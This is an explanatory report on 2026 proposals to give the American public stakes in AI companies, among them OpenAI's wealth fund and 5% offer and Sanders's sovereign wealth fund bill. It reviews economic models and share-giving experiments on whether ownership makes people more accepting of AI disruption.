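# Does owning a stake in AI companies change public attitudes toward AI disruption?

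## What a stake in AI companies would be and who proposes one

Politicians and AI companies in the United States have proposed giving the public a share of the AI industry's value. The proposals, most of them from 2026, range from a donated holding of a few percent in one company to a public fund that would own half of every big AI firm. Supporters argue that the gains from AI will otherwise go to very few people. Some also expect that people who own part of the industry will be more willing to accept AI disruption, meaning the losses and upheaval that AI brings, above all to jobs and pay, but also to communities, safety and security. Researchers can test that prediction against earlier cases in which ordinary people came to own part of an industry.

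### What a person can own

A stake is any claim on a company's value. The simplest kind is a share, which is a unit of ownership. Its owner gains when the price rises, loses when it falls, and receives a dividend if the company pays out some of its profit. Most ordinary shares also carry a vote on who sits on the board and on large decisions such as mergers. But many companies pay no dividend, and some founders keep special shares with extra votes, so someone who owns a tenth of a company's shares may receive no cash and have much less than a tenth of the votes.

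Most small investors own shares indirectly, through an index fund. The fund pools their money and buys shares in every company on a list, in proportion to each company's size. The best-known list is the S&P 500, which covers about 500 large American companies. The investors get the gains and losses, while the fund's manager holds the shares and usually casts the shareholder votes.

The proposals for AI use several arrangements, and a citizen would experience them very differently.

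| Form of stake | Does the person see the asset? | Can the person sell it? | Can the person vote? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares in the person's own name | Yes, with a daily price | Yes | Usually |
| An account for each child, such as the US government's Trump Accounts | Yes, as a balance | Only as an adult | Rarely, since a fund manager holds the shares |
| Public wealth fund without a citizen dividend | Only in official reports | No | No, the fund's managers vote |
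| Public wealth fund with a citizen dividend | The payment, but not the shares | No | No, the fund's managers vote |
| Government holding | Only in the news | No | No, officials vote if anyone does |
| Employee shares | Yes | Often only after a waiting period | Often, once the employee owns them outright |
| Pension holdings | Sometimes, as a balance | Not before retirement, as a rule | No, the pension's managers vote |

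A public wealth fund, also called a sovereign wealth fund, is a pool of investments that a state owns on behalf of its citizens. The Fulcrum counts more than 100 of them in over 60 countries, with more than $10 trillion in total. The largest is Norway's, at $2.1 trillion, which grew out of oil revenue and now supplies more of the national budget than oil profits do. Norwegians benefit through public spending, while Alaska's fund pays a citizen dividend, a regular equal payment to every resident. Alaskans can therefore connect their fund with a deposit in their bank accounts, which could matter a good deal if the aim is to change how people feel about the companies the money comes from.

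### Altman's fund of 2021

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, proposed an American Equity Fund in 2021. He expected AI to make goods and services much cheaper, because labour accounts for so much of their cost, and wanted to spread the wealth as wages became less important. Companies above a certain size would pay 2.5% of their market value into the fund each year in shares, and landowners would pay 2.5% of the value of their land in cash. Each adult citizen would receive money and shares from the fund every year.

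If a company paid the annual 2.5% by issuing new shares, an investor who owned all of it at the start and never traded would own about 78% after ten years. Altman's plan would also have given people shares of their own, which goes further than OpenAI's current proposal. Congress never enacted Altman's plan.

### OpenAI's Public Wealth Fund and the 5% stake

OpenAI itself proposed a Public Wealth Fund in a set of policy recommendations released on April 6, 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026). The case for such a fund, according to Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*, is that if machines do more of the work, less of what the economy produces goes to wages and more goes to whoever owns the machines. People who live on their wages then fall behind unless they become owners too.

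DevStyler reports that under OpenAI's plan, policymakers and AI companies would fill the fund together. The fund would buy long-term assets in AI firms and in other businesses that adopt their products, and could pay the returns directly to citizens. The value of such a broad fund would depend on American business in general, so it would give people a weaker interest in AI companies than one that invested only in them. The plan does not set how much each company would pay in, leaving that to later negotiation. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), the web page that accompanies the plan, calls the company's ideas "early and exploratory" and offers them as a starting point for discussion.

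OpenAI was in early talks about giving the Trump administration 5% of the company, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026), published on July 2. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* gives a range of 1% to 5%, which OpenAI would donate at no cost to taxpayers. Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026) reports that Altman first pitched the idea to the administration in early 2025 and raised it again with senior officials in the first days of June 2026, during wider talks about AI regulation. Altman wanted every leading AI company to give up 5%, according to Moon's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (2026).

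Altman's stated reason is that a financial stake is the best way to share the gains from AI. The commentary *OpenAI wants to give us 5% of its success* offers a less generous explanation, that he hopes to head off a backlash against AI and please the administration. Both explanations could be true, but only heading off a backlash depends on ownership changing people's attitudes toward AI. No completed transfer of OpenAI shares was publicly known by early December 2026.

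### Sanders's American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, introduced a much larger plan on June 18, 2026. His Senate office describes a one-time tax of 50% on the stock of the largest AI companies, paid in shares, in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. Broadband Breakfast reports that the tax would apply to companies that engage in AI activities and take in at least $200 million a year. A company with other lines of business would have to split them off, and the public would own part of only the AI business.

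Sanders's office estimates that the resulting fund would be worth $7 trillion at current valuations and suggests paying out 5% of it each year. That would be $350 billion, or about $1,030 a person for a population of roughly 340 million, in line with the office's figure of "more than $1,000". Unless the companies paid dividends worth 5% of their value, the fund would have to sell shares every year to cover the difference.

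If the companies in Sanders's estimate gave 5% of their stock instead of half, the fund would hold about $700 billion, and paying out 5% of the fund each year would give each American around $100. A 5% stake in OpenAI alone would bring only a fraction of that. An extra $100 per person would make little difference to a household that has lost a salary to AI, and even $1,030 per person would replace only a small part of most people's pay.

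Sanders's office also says that if AI companies lose value, the companies would bear the losses and the federal government would not. That is right in the sense that the government would have paid nothing for the shares. But if share prices fell by half, the fund would still shrink to $3.5 trillion, and the yearly payment would shrink too.

The bill differs from the other proposals in its use of votes. A seven-member commission would vote the public's shares to block corporate decisions it judged harmful. The president would nominate the members from a bipartisan list drawn up by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. Sanders wants the public to be able to slow AI down, so the bill does not depend on owners coming to accept disruption. If ownership did make people fonder of the industry, it might make them less willing to use that power.

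When the bill appeared, Mollenkamp (2026), in *Sovereign Wealth Fund Tax on AI Companies Unveiled by Sanders*, called it unlikely to become law under Republican control. Democrats won both houses of Congress from January 2027 in the November 2026 midterms, which improves the bill's chances of a hearing more than its chances of passage. Unfinished bills lapse when a Congress ends, so Sanders would have to reintroduce it. President Trump could also veto it.

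### Trump's statements and the government's own holdings

Tech Times reported that on June 5, 2026, President Trump said the federal government might take stakes in leading AI companies, and named OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI. Later that month he argued in favor of the idea, saying that if Americans can benefit from AI's success, "the American people will like it better" (Hale, 2026, *'It would make 'em rich'*). Vice President JD Vance also indicated in June that the White House would support government ownership of AI stock.

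The administration had already acquired stakes in other industries. By December 1 it had stakes in 41 companies, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. The best known is a 9.9% share of the chipmaker Intel, which the government obtained in 2025. According to documents from a shareholder lawsuit, described in *USA Inc. could become Nvidia's next big shareholder* (Primack, 2026), a Commerce Department lawyer warned Intel's finance chief against the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation", and Intel's board believed it had little choice. Trump also had leverage because Intel was counting on federal grants for chip manufacturing.

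By December 2026, discussion of a government stake had turned to Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that AI systems run on. Senior White House officials wanted people to take Trump's remarks about a stake seriously, but he had not brought the proposal to the company. EconoTimes' *Trump Weighs U.S. Government Stake in Nvidia After Intel Deal* (2026) gave no size, price or timetable. *Trump Pushes Federal Stake in Nvidia As Cabinet Official Warns Against It* (Charles, 2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had warned against the purchase.

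Citizens have only an indirect stake in a holding of this kind, because the income goes to the government. Fortune (2026) pointed out at the end of July that no rule directs any of it to people who have lost a job or part of their pay to AI. If Trump is right that Americans will like AI better once they benefit from it, they would first have to notice a benefit, and the Intel stake doesn't give them a visible one. Trump's advisers were still weighing how to structure any stakes in AI companies when Semafor reported on their discussions, so a direct payment to citizens remained possible.

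### Anthropic's position

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was not in talks with the administration about giving it shares, a person familiar with the matter said in June. Tech Times read this as a refusal, but the absence of talks does not show that Anthropic rejects public ownership in principle. Relations between the company and the administration were already bad. In February 2026, Anthropic had insisted on safeguards before the Pentagon could use its models, and Trump responded by telling federal agencies to stop using its technology.

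Tech Times described the proposed stakes as voluntary for now. The Intel documents are a reason to doubt how voluntary they would be in practice, and Semafor suggested that export controls on Anthropic could become a step towards the government taking a share in the company. Semafor also expected AI firms to keep speaking against equity stakes when asked, which makes OpenAI's offer look like an exception.

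### Who owns shares already

Many Americans have a stake in AI without any new law. Gallup's 2025 poll found that 62% of US adults owned stock, including through funds and retirement accounts. Ordinary index funds hold a good deal of their money in AI companies. At the end of 2024, the holdings in CapEdge's *MoA Equity Index Fund* included 6.5% in Nvidia, 6.2% in Microsoft, 4.0% in Amazon, 2.5% in Meta and 2.2% in one class of shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company. These made up about 21% of the fund, so a saver with $10,000 in it had more than $2,100 in five companies that were spending heavily on AI. Few of these savers will have picked the companies themselves, and many probably couldn't name them.

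The richest tenth of households own roughly nine-tenths of all household-owned stock, according to Federal Reserve data from recent years. If AI shares follow the general pattern, about $90 of every $100 they add to household wealth goes to the richest tenth, and the other nine-tenths of households divide the remaining $10. A fund with equal shares for everyone would instead give about $10 to the richest tenth and $90 to everyone else, including the four in ten adults who own no stock.

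Public pension funds, which invest for teachers, police officers and other state and city workers, also hold shares in large American companies, including AI firms. A member's pension depends little on how those shares perform, because most of these schemes promise a pension based on salary and years of service. A retired teacher's monthly cheque stays the same if Nvidia's share price doubles. If the price collapses, the government that runs the scheme has to cover most of the shortfall.

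A large majority of American adults already own some stock, usually in small amounts that are not readily visible to them. The new proposals would add a stake that is distributed more equally and, in some versions, is easier to see. Trump expects people to like AI better once they share in its success. Does owning part of an industry change what people think of it, and would it do so for someone whose job the industry had put at risk?

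## How ownership could change a person's political views

Owning a stake in AI companies could change people's politics in at least five ways. They might want to protect their own money, learn something about the economy from watching the asset, come to identify with the company, feel uneasy about voting against something they own, or decide that the industry has treated them fairly. A public share scheme meant to make AI disruption more acceptable would need a different design depending on which of these effects it relies on. For example, a fund that people never look at can still serve their financial interest, but it won't teach them much about the economy.

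The answers below are mostly inferences from the logic of each mechanism.

| Mechanism | What changes | Does it need a large stake? | Must the owner see or trade the asset? | Does it survive selling? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pocketbook motive | She opposes rules that lower the value of her stake | Yes | She must know what it is worth or what it pays | No |
| Learning about the economy | Her view of what is good for the country | No | Yes, she needs a price to follow, and trading helps | Yes |
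| Identification | Her warmth towards the company | No | She must know which company it is | It probably fades |
| Discomfort | Her willingness to vote against the company | No | She must know what she owns | Probably not |
| Fair treatment | Her willingness to accept losses | Large enough not to look like a token | She must notice the benefit, but need not trade | Probably, since she keeps the money |

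### The pocketbook rule

The pocketbook motive is the easiest of the five to put into numbers. An owner who thinks only of her own finances favours a regulation if:

**value to her of the harm avoided > value of her stake × percentage fall in the companies' value**

*Firm Ownership and Pollution* (Kwok, Spiro and van Benthem, 2025) models shareholders who vote on whether a firm should clean up its pollution. Everyone breathes the cleaner air, but each shareholder pays for it in proportion to her holding, so small owners want more cleanup than large ones. *Voting on Public Goods* (Döttling, Levit and colleagues, 2024) applies the same reasoning to public elections, where a voter weighs her benefit from a policy against her average stake in all the firms.

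Five percent of an AI company worth $1 trillion is $50 billion, or about $147 for each of the roughly 340 million Americans. A fund of $7 trillion, the size Sanders's office expects, would come to about $20,600 each. If it paid out 4% a year, a little less than his office suggests, each person would get about $824 a year.

Suppose a safety rule cuts the companies' value by 10%. The person with $147 loses about $15, which gives her little reason to oppose the rule. She should favour it if the protection is worth more than $15 to her. The person with $20,600 loses about $2,060 and has more reason to hesitate. But she can't sell her part of the fund, so she would experience the loss as a yearly payment about $82 smaller.

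These calculations assume that every resident, including children, has an equal share, that the fall in value is permanent and reaches citizens in full, and that the rule doesn't otherwise affect the person's pay or the prices she faces. They also leave out any AI shares she already owns. A saver with $200,000 in an ordinary index fund may have about $42,000 in companies that are spending heavily on AI, twice as much as Sanders's fund would give her. If financial self-interest affects political views, the effect should already be visible among people like her.

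Under this rule, if everyone owned an equal share of the companies and bore an equal share of the harm, each person would favour exactly those regulations whose total benefit exceeded their cost to the companies. Kwok and colleagues prove this for shareholders. Full public ownership would mean that each person bore one 340-millionth of any loss. With half the shares in public hands, as under Sanders's bill, citizens would favour regulations that cost the companies up to twice what the public gained. With 5% it would be up to twenty times, and with no stake there would be no limit. A supporter of public ownership could therefore argue that a larger stake makes voters weigh costs more sensibly. The argument is weaker for AI than for air pollution, because AI disruption will take away some people's livelihoods and leave others unaffected.

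Voting out of financial self-interest is an old puzzle because a single vote is so unlikely to decide an election. *Investor Behavior and the Benefits of Direct Stock Ownership* (Bernard, Cade and Hodge, 2018) cites an estimate that one voter has roughly a one in ten million chance of deciding a close US national election. Multiplying $2,060 by that chance gives an expected gain of about a fiftieth of a cent from voting to protect the stake, too little to motivate a strictly calculating owner. Bernard and colleagues suggest that people overrate their influence over events, so an owner may vote as though her ballot could move the share price. Financial self-interest needs some bias like this to influence elections.

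### Learning, loyalty and fairness

A person with a sociotropic motive supports a policy because she thinks it is good for the country's economy, whatever it does for her own finances. Jha and Shayo (2019), in *Valuing Peace*, argue that financial markets expose people to the wider economy in a way that everyday purchases do not. An owner who checks an asset's price every week starts to notice which events move it. She may read more financial news and give economic risks more weight when she next votes.

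In Jha and Shayo's experiment with Israeli voters, stakes of only $50 or $100 moved votes towards parties that favoured peace talks. The effect was at least as strong among people who had to sell before election day. They no longer had a stake to protect when they voted, so financial self-interest is a poor explanation. Jha and Shayo do not rule out that it would matter with larger stakes.

Peace tends to raise share prices and is good for most people. AI share prices could be a much more misleading guide to what is good for the country, because they reflect expected profits. They can rise on news of layoffs and fall on news of a safety rule that most people would welcome. An owner who judges how the country is doing by these prices could conclude that regulation is bad for America. Or she could notice that her shares go up when companies replace staff with AI, and become more worried about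 AI than before. So it isn't obvious whether learning from share prices would make her more or less favorable toward AI. If she owns her stake through a public wealth fund and it appears only in official reports, she may not learn anything from it.

Ownership could change how a person feels about a particular company through identification. Bernard and colleagues expect people to identify more closely with a company once they own part of it, and then to think better of it, because people like to think well of themselves and of whatever they are associated with. Familiarity may add to this, since an owner is likely to read more about the company and people tend to like what they know.

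This kind of loyalty is to one firm, so it could leave a person's views of the industry unchanged. Someone with shares in OpenAI might welcome a rule that hurt Google. Owning a stake in every AI company would remove that rivalry, but it would probably also weaken the loyalty, since few people feel much affection for an index fund.

Ownership could also affect a person's political views through cognitive dissonance, even if she has no affection for the company. Cognitive dissonance is the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs or acting against one's own beliefs. An owner who thinks she ought to support her company feels it when she considers voting for a rule that would hurt the company. She can relieve it by voting against the rule, or by telling herself that one vote makes no difference and then voting as she had intended. In their experiment with Starbucks shares, Bernard and colleagues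 found more discomfort among owners but no average shift in their views on regulation, as one would expect if many of them told themselves that their vote made no difference. A citizen who received her stake automatically may not feel any duty to support the companies in the first place.

People sometimes accept a loss if they think the rules were reasonable and those who gained have shared the proceeds. A public stake in AI companies might therefore make people more willing to accept the industry and the rules governing it as legitimate, even when they lose out. The size of the stake would matter less than how it compared with what others received. An equal dividend of a few hundred dollars could seem fair if everyone's gains were modest, but it could look like a bribe to someone who had lost her job while a founder became a hundred times richer.

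A fall in share prices would matter a great deal to someone motivated by their own finances. It would matter much less to someone motivated by fairness, who would be more troubled to learn that insiders had kept the best shares for themselves. A sense of ownership can also make people more demanding. Citizens who believe an industry partly belongs to them may feel entitled to tell it what to do, which is roughly what Sanders has in mind.

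### Roemer's model of profitable harms

The economist John Roemer examined in a 1993 paper what would happen to policy if everyone's ownership changed at once. He focused on "public bads" (harms that a whole population shares) that raise profits. Pollution is the standard example, and *A Future for Socialism* (Roemer, 1995) adds lax enforcement of workplace safety, cigarette advertising and wars that make imports cheaper.

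The model in that article has a few rich citizens and many with middling or low wealth, but all of them begin with an equal share of every firm. They first decide how much to consume, save and invest. Then they vote on how much pollution to allow. More pollution lets the firms produce more, and everyone is exposed to the same amount of it. Finally, the firms produce and pay their owners. Each class has some influence on the vote, and Roemer varies how much.

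He compares two versions of this economy. In one, people can sell their shares for goods. In the other, they can only exchange shares for other shares, using coupons that the state gives out equally.

In Roemer's model, when people can sell their shares for goods, the poor and the middle class sell many of them to consume more sooner. The rich then collect most of the profits and have the strongest interest in pollution. Under a coupon system, where shares can't be sold for goods, ownership stays widely spread, and pollution was lower at every level of political influence Roemer tried. When the rich held 24% of the influence, pollution was 50% higher if shares could be sold. The poor and the middle class were better off under the coupon system, although firms invested less. Roemer calculated these results for one example and had no general theorem, and he warned that the net effect is hard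 to predict in theory.

A shorter version from Roemer's 1994 book, which Yunker (2003), in *Capital Wealth Inequality and Public Bads*, sets out, makes the reason clearer. Let B be the amount of the harm, w(B) a person's wage, Π(B) total profits and θ her share of those profits. The harm costs her bB², where b measures how much she dislikes it. Her preferred amount is the point at which

**w′(B) + θΠ′(B) = 2bB**

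The left side is the extra income she gets, through her wage and her shares, from a little more of the harm, and the right side is the extra suffering. A larger θ raises the left side, so she accepts more harm.

Suppose one more unit of pollution adds $1 to everyone's wage and an average of $1 per citizen to profits. Someone without shares accepts the pollution if it does her less than $1 of harm. Someone with an equal share accepts up to $2 of harm. If 1% of the population split all the shares equally, each of them receives $100 in profits and accepts up to $101 of harm.

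Dividing the shares equally therefore moves the two groups' tolerance for pollution in opposite directions. The harm per person that the 99% will accept rises from $1 to $2, while the amount the former owners will accept falls from $101 to $2. The effect on policy depends on how much influence each group had before. If the owners had 10% of the political influence, policy allowed up to about $11 of harm per person, and equal ownership cuts that to $2. If they had only 1%, in proportion to their numbers, policy doesn't change. If the majority alone decided policy, equal ownership raises the accepted harm from $1 to $2. Biais and Perotti's theory of privatisation relies on this last case, with governments spreading shares widely so that the median voter has profits to protect.

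By this logic, little would change if AI companies gave the public 5% of their shares. Present owners would keep 95% of their interest in light regulation, and everyone else would gain a very small one. A fund with half the shares would affect both groups more. The richest tenth of households own most American stock and probably have more than a tenth of the influence on policy. Because the fund would give them less reason to oppose regulation, it might well lead to stricter rules on AI, even as ordinary citizens grew somewhat more protective of AI profits.

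Whether people can sell their stake also matters. Like Roemer's coupons, a stake in a public wealth fund can't be cashed in. If people held shares in their own names, they could sell them, and the shares could end up with the rich again within a few years.

In *Roemer and Market Socialism*, Wonnell (1998) called Roemer's claim that his scheme would lead to greener politics problematic, and expected the scheme to create perverse incentives. Yunker rebuilt the model with more conventional assumptions about production and about how people value income and leisure. In the simplest version, the size of people's stakes did not affect how much pollution they preferred, because pollution raised every income by the same percentage and rich and poor would give up the same percentage of their income for cleaner air.

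In a more flexible version of the model, the result depended mainly on how easily firms could use pollution in place of labour. When one person owned 90% of the capital and another owned 10%, the richer one preferred about 28% more pollution if substitution was easy and about 21% less if it was hard. Yunker also cites a finding that richer districts in California were more likely than poorer ones to vote against environmental measures. That fits Roemer's account, although rich and poor districts differ in many ways besides share ownership.

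For AI, the corresponding input is the amount of automation that the law allows. Much automation is meant to replace labour, so substitution is easy, which favours Roemer's result over Yunker's exceptions. But in Roemer's equation the harm raises wages, as pollution may do when it lets a factory produce more. This assumption fits AI badly, because AI disruption would lower the wages of the people it displaces. For those workers the wage term is negative, and their share of the extra profits has to make up for the lost pay before they will accept any disruption.

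Sanders's bill would also give the public votes inside the companies, where spreading shares has a somewhat different effect. In Kwok and colleagues' model, moving shares from a large owner to someone who had none cannot make a firm pollute more, because voting power passes to people who bear less of the cost of cleaning up. But moving them to someone who already owns a sizable stake can make it pollute more. In one example, an owner with 20% of a firm receives another 6%, still casts the deciding vote, and now wants less cleaning up than before.

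According to Döttling and colleagues, voters who expect shareholders to restrain a company support less regulation of it. If Sanders's fund were created, support for AI regulation could therefore fall simply because people trusted the fund's commission to restrain AI companies. A pollster could easily mistake that drop for a friendlier attitude to AI.

### AI shares as insurance for workers

A worker who fears losing her job to AI has a further reason to want shares in AI companies. If those companies succeed in automating her job, their profits should rise, so the shares could pay out just when her wages stop. With enough of this protection, which investors call a hedge, she could lose her job without becoming poorer, and she would have much less reason to vote for slowing AI down.

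No current proposal comes close to that. If she earns $60,000, it would take about 73 of the $824 dividends to replace one year's pay. Replacing her salary every year at a 4% payout would take $1.5 million in shares. If AI's success tripled the fund's value, her dividend would still be only about $2,470. Even if she could sell her part of the fund at today's value, the $20,600 would replace only about four months' pay. The $147 from a 5% stake in one company would be less than a day's pay.

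An equal stake is poor insurance against job loss partly because it pays the same amount to workers who lose their jobs and those who keep them. Ordinary insurance collects a little from everyone and pays a lot to the few who suffer the loss. A 4% payout on $7 trillion is $280 billion a year. If ten million people lost jobs that paid $60,000, dividing that sum among them would give each $28,000, nearly half of their old pay. Dividing it equally among all residents would give each person $824.

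AI shares may also fail as a hedge against job loss. Competition between AI companies could push the price of AI so low that their customers get most of the gain, which a fund that held only AI developers would miss. Share prices also already include what investors expect, so AI could put many people out of work when investors expected it to without AI shares rising.

Under the pocketbook rule, a worker who owns a stake would still favour regulation if her job were at enough risk. Suppose the regulation that takes 10% off the companies' value also protects her from some chance of losing a year's pay. She comes out ahead if that chance is more than about 3.4% with the $20,600 stake, or about one in 4,000 with the $147 stake. Unemployment benefits would raise these thresholds somewhat, and a strong dislike of risk would lower them. A worker who sees AI as a serious threat to her job would put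 the chance well above either threshold, so she would have good financial reasons to favour the regulation even with the largest stake on offer. If an equal stake changes people's views by changing their financial interests, it should do so mainly among those whose jobs are safe.

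## Experiments that gave people shares

People with higher incomes or more faith in markets are more likely to buy shares, so comparing the politics of owners and non-owners reveals little about the effect of ownership. Researchers can avoid this problem, called selection, by giving out shares at random.

Two experiments, in Israel and England, found that giving people stakes of $100 or less shifted their political views modestly, and that most of the shift remained a year later. A third found that giving people $20 of Starbucks stock had no detectable effect on their average opinion of a law that would hurt Starbucks. None of the three was designed to give people a stake in a company that threatened their jobs.

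### How the experiments worked

Jha and Shayo ran their experiment in the weeks before Israel's March 2015 election. Margalit and Shayo ran one in England in the summer of 2016, reported in *How Markets Shape Values and Political Preferences* (2021). Bernard and colleagues gave shares to graduate business students at three universities during the 2016–17 academic year.

| Experiment | Participants | Stake | Comparison group | What owners did |
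|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israel | 1,345 Jewish voters | $50 or $100, mostly in an Israeli or Palestinian bank, telecoms company or share index | Nothing to invest | Made a decision every week for up to seven weeks |
| England | About 2,700 adults | £50 spread over three companies | Nothing to invest, £50 of play money, or £50 riding on baseball teams | Made a decision every week for six weeks |
| Starbucks | 269 business students | $20 in Starbucks | $20 in Microsoft, Procter & Gamble or 3M | Held the shares and read a monthly email |

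The Israeli and English owners had to log in every week, look at the latest prices and record a decision, even if it was to do nothing. Missing a week cost them about a tenth of their portfolio. The Israelis could trade only a tenth of their holdings at a time. The English could move all their money among their three companies and were asked on the website to explain their choices in writing. Students with Starbucks shares had no decisions to make and could not cash out until a fixed date four to five months after they started.

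Participants who guess the purpose of a study may give the answers they think the researchers want. In Israel and England, the researchers therefore asked the political questions in separate surveys with no visible link to the investing. When Jha and Shayo asked people what the study could teach researchers, one person mentioned the election and seven mentioned another connection with politics. The Starbucks experiment had less protection against this problem, because the students answered questions about the company and the law in the same survey.

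In Israel, the stake was technically a claim on the researchers' own funds, with a value that tracked a share price. Participants gained or lost money as shareholders would but had no vote in any company, much like citizens with a stake in a public wealth fund.

### How far views moved

Israeli politics divides mainly over the conflict with the Palestinians. In 2015, parties on the right were sceptical of peace talks, and parties on the left wanted to restart them. Among people assigned assets, 31.2% voted for the right and 30.9% for the left, compared with 35.8% and 24.8% in the group without assets.

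After adjusting for people's previous votes, income, religion and other traits, Jha and Shayo estimated that the right lost 4.4 percentage points and the left gained 5.9. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true effects that fits the data reasonably well, is 1.4 to 10.4 points for the left's gain. For the right, it runs from a loss of 9.1 points to a gain of 0.3, so that result is a little less certain. The sample had twice the normal proportion of centrists, who change their votes easily. When Jha and Shayo reweighted it to match the electorate, the left's gain shrank to 4.3 points and the right's loss grew to 5.1.

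The English experiment measured views about economic fairness, such as whether people who don't get ahead have only themselves to blame. Owners of real shares moved to the right by 11 to 14% of the gap between the average Labour voter and the average Conservative voter. The lower figure covers everyone the researchers assigned to invest, including those who never logged in, and the higher one estimates the effect on people who took part. The confidence interval for the lower figure, calculated from details in an earlier draft, *How do Markets Shape Preferences?* (Margalit and Shayo, 2017), runs from about 1% of the gap to about 22%.

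Owners also became less supportive of regulating and taxing finance. The survey asked about higher taxes on stock-market gains, limits on financial-sector pay, tougher rules on tax havens and a tax on financial transactions. In the draft, the shift on these questions was 17 to 21% of the gap between the parties, with a confidence interval that just includes zero. Owners' views on government spending for the unemployed did not change, according to the two researchers' VoxEU summary.

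If AI shares worked the same way, owners would become slightly less supportive of taxing and regulating AI companies but remain just as willing to support people who lost their jobs. The Israeli results make the second prediction less certain, because owners there became less inclined to hold the government responsible for helping the poor, even though their views on economic policy did not shift overall.

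The largest policy effect in England was on support for letting Britons invest part of their National Insurance contributions, which help fund the state pension, in the stock market. Britain voted to leave the European Union during the experiment, and markets became turbulent. Support fell from about 34% to 24% among people with nothing to invest, but only from about 36% to 32% among those who had been investing. Margalit and Shayo estimated the effect of owning real shares at 7.5 percentage points, with a confidence interval of roughly 3 to 12.

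Investing therefore kept people from losing confidence in the stock market but did not raise their confidence above its earlier level. A stake in AI companies might have a similar effect. It could be hard to see in ordinary times but appear after a scandal or an accident, when support for the industry might fall less among owners than among everyone else.

### A law that would hurt the company

Bernard and colleagues asked a question closer to the one AI raises. Students rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to vote for a statewide minimum wage of $15 an hour. They read that opponents thought it would reduce the profits of businesses with many low-paid workers, while supporters thought it was fair and would keep families out of poverty. The researchers picked the three comparison companies partly because those companies were less likely than Starbucks to pay employees under $15.

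Starbucks owners were not detectably less willing to vote for the law. Their answers were 0.044 standard deviations closer to the company's interests, or about one point on the 100-point scale. If ownership had no effect, a gap at least that large would occur by chance 72% of the time. The confidence interval runs from about 6 points against the company to about 9 points in its favour.

This result rules out a large effect, but it doesn't contradict the English experiment. The shift in England was only about 0.09 of a standard deviation, well inside the Starbucks interval. Bernard and colleagues would have needed roughly 3,000 students to detect an effect of that size reliably, and they had 258 answers to this question. They also calculated that someone who had expected ownership to move views by 20 points, give or take 10, should expect about 3 after seeing the data.

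Owners did report more discomfort at the thought of voting for a measure that would harm Starbucks. The difference was 0.27 of a standard deviation, and one that large would occur by chance about 3% of the time. The average answer across all students was 3.6 on a 1-to-7 scale, slightly below the midpoint, so most were probably not very troubled. Owners felt no warmer towards Starbucks than other students did, although they looked up information about it somewhat more often. This is weak evidence that a small stake makes people identify with a company.

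The effect on views of the law was larger among older students and US nationals, which Bernard and colleagues link to these students being more likely to vote on American laws. Owning Starbucks shares moved US nationals about 16 points further towards the company's side than it moved foreign students, partly because foreign owners moved slightly the other way. Among US nationals alone, a difference this large between owners and non-owners would arise by chance about 9% of the time if ownership had no effect, and the researchers had not planned that comparison.

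They had planned 18 tests, checking six personal characteristics against three outcomes. About two would be expected to pass their 10% significance threshold by chance, and five passed. The result for likely voters is worth following up because they decide elections, but a sample of 152 US nationals can't establish it.

### Why small stakes moved votes

A third of the Israelis given assets had to sell them the weekend before the election, so they no longer stood to gain if a vote for peace talks raised share prices. If financial self-interest explained the votes, the effect of owning assets should have disappeared or shrunk among these early sellers.

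Jha and Shayo scored each vote as right, centre or left. Among people who could keep their assets past election day, the effect was equivalent to about 8 in every 100 moving one step to the left. Among the early sellers, it was about twice as large, equivalent to about 15 in every 100.

Two other comparisons support this. Some participants started with vouchers for buying shares instead of the shares themselves. Because of limits on trading, they held at most 35% of their portfolio in shares on election day, while people who started with shares held at least 66%. The effect on votes did not differ reliably between the two groups. Stakes of $50 also had almost as large an effect as stakes of $100.

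The sums were also too small to make a financial motive plausible. During the experiment, a 1% rise in the right's predicted share of the vote was associated with a fall of about 1.6% in the Israeli assets. Even if a participant's own vote had caused such a rise, she would have lost about $1.60 on a $100 investment.

Early sellers could have bought shares with their own money, which would have restored the financial motive. Jha and Shayo found some increase in outside trading, but it explained little of the effect. The small size of the stake is a more important limitation for AI. The test shows that a stake worth about a day's pay did not change votes through self-interest, but it doesn't show what a stake worth several months' pay would do.

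People's picture of the economy did change. Participants with assets read about a fifth more financial news outlets and were better at saying how the stock market had recently performed. They also became somewhat more likely to expect a peace agreement to help Israel's economy, while their expectations about their own finances stayed the same. This pattern is consistent with a sociotropic motive. But the new economic expectations and greater attention to economic issues together accounted for only about 30% of the increased support for peace concessions, and the rest remains unexplained.

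Margalit and Shayo used their comparison groups to separate the effects of real money, real companies and the activity of investing. On the fairness questions, people with real shares moved right by 0.12 on the index in the 2017 draft. People investing play money in the same companies moved by 0.05, and people with real money on American baseball teams moved by 0.04. Only the first figure is clearly different from zero. Margalit and Shayo conclude that the effect requires both a real stake and real companies, and they attribute it to people becoming more familiar with markets and less distrustful of them.

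That conclusion is slightly stronger than the data support. The play-money and baseball groups had only about 310 people each, so their estimates are imprecise, and the differences between the groups could be due to chance. Among Labour voters, play money had almost the same estimated effect as real money. On pensions, both comparison groups moved about 5 points, two-thirds as far as the owners of real shares. Some of the apparent effect of ownership may come from spending six weekends thinking about investments.

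Self-interest is again a weak explanation for opposition to taxing share gains. If someone's £50 investment grew by 10% and the government taxed the gain at 20%, she would lose £1. Her opposition probably reflects a changed view of markets.

### Who changed and for how long

People new to investing tended to change their views the most. In Israel, support for peace concessions rose by 0.16 on Jha and Shayo's index among people who had not recently traded shares, compared with 0.11 in the whole sample. In England, Labour voters moved further to the right than Conservatives did, although Margalit and Shayo's estimates for the two groups overlap. A scheme that gave everyone shares would reach many people like these.

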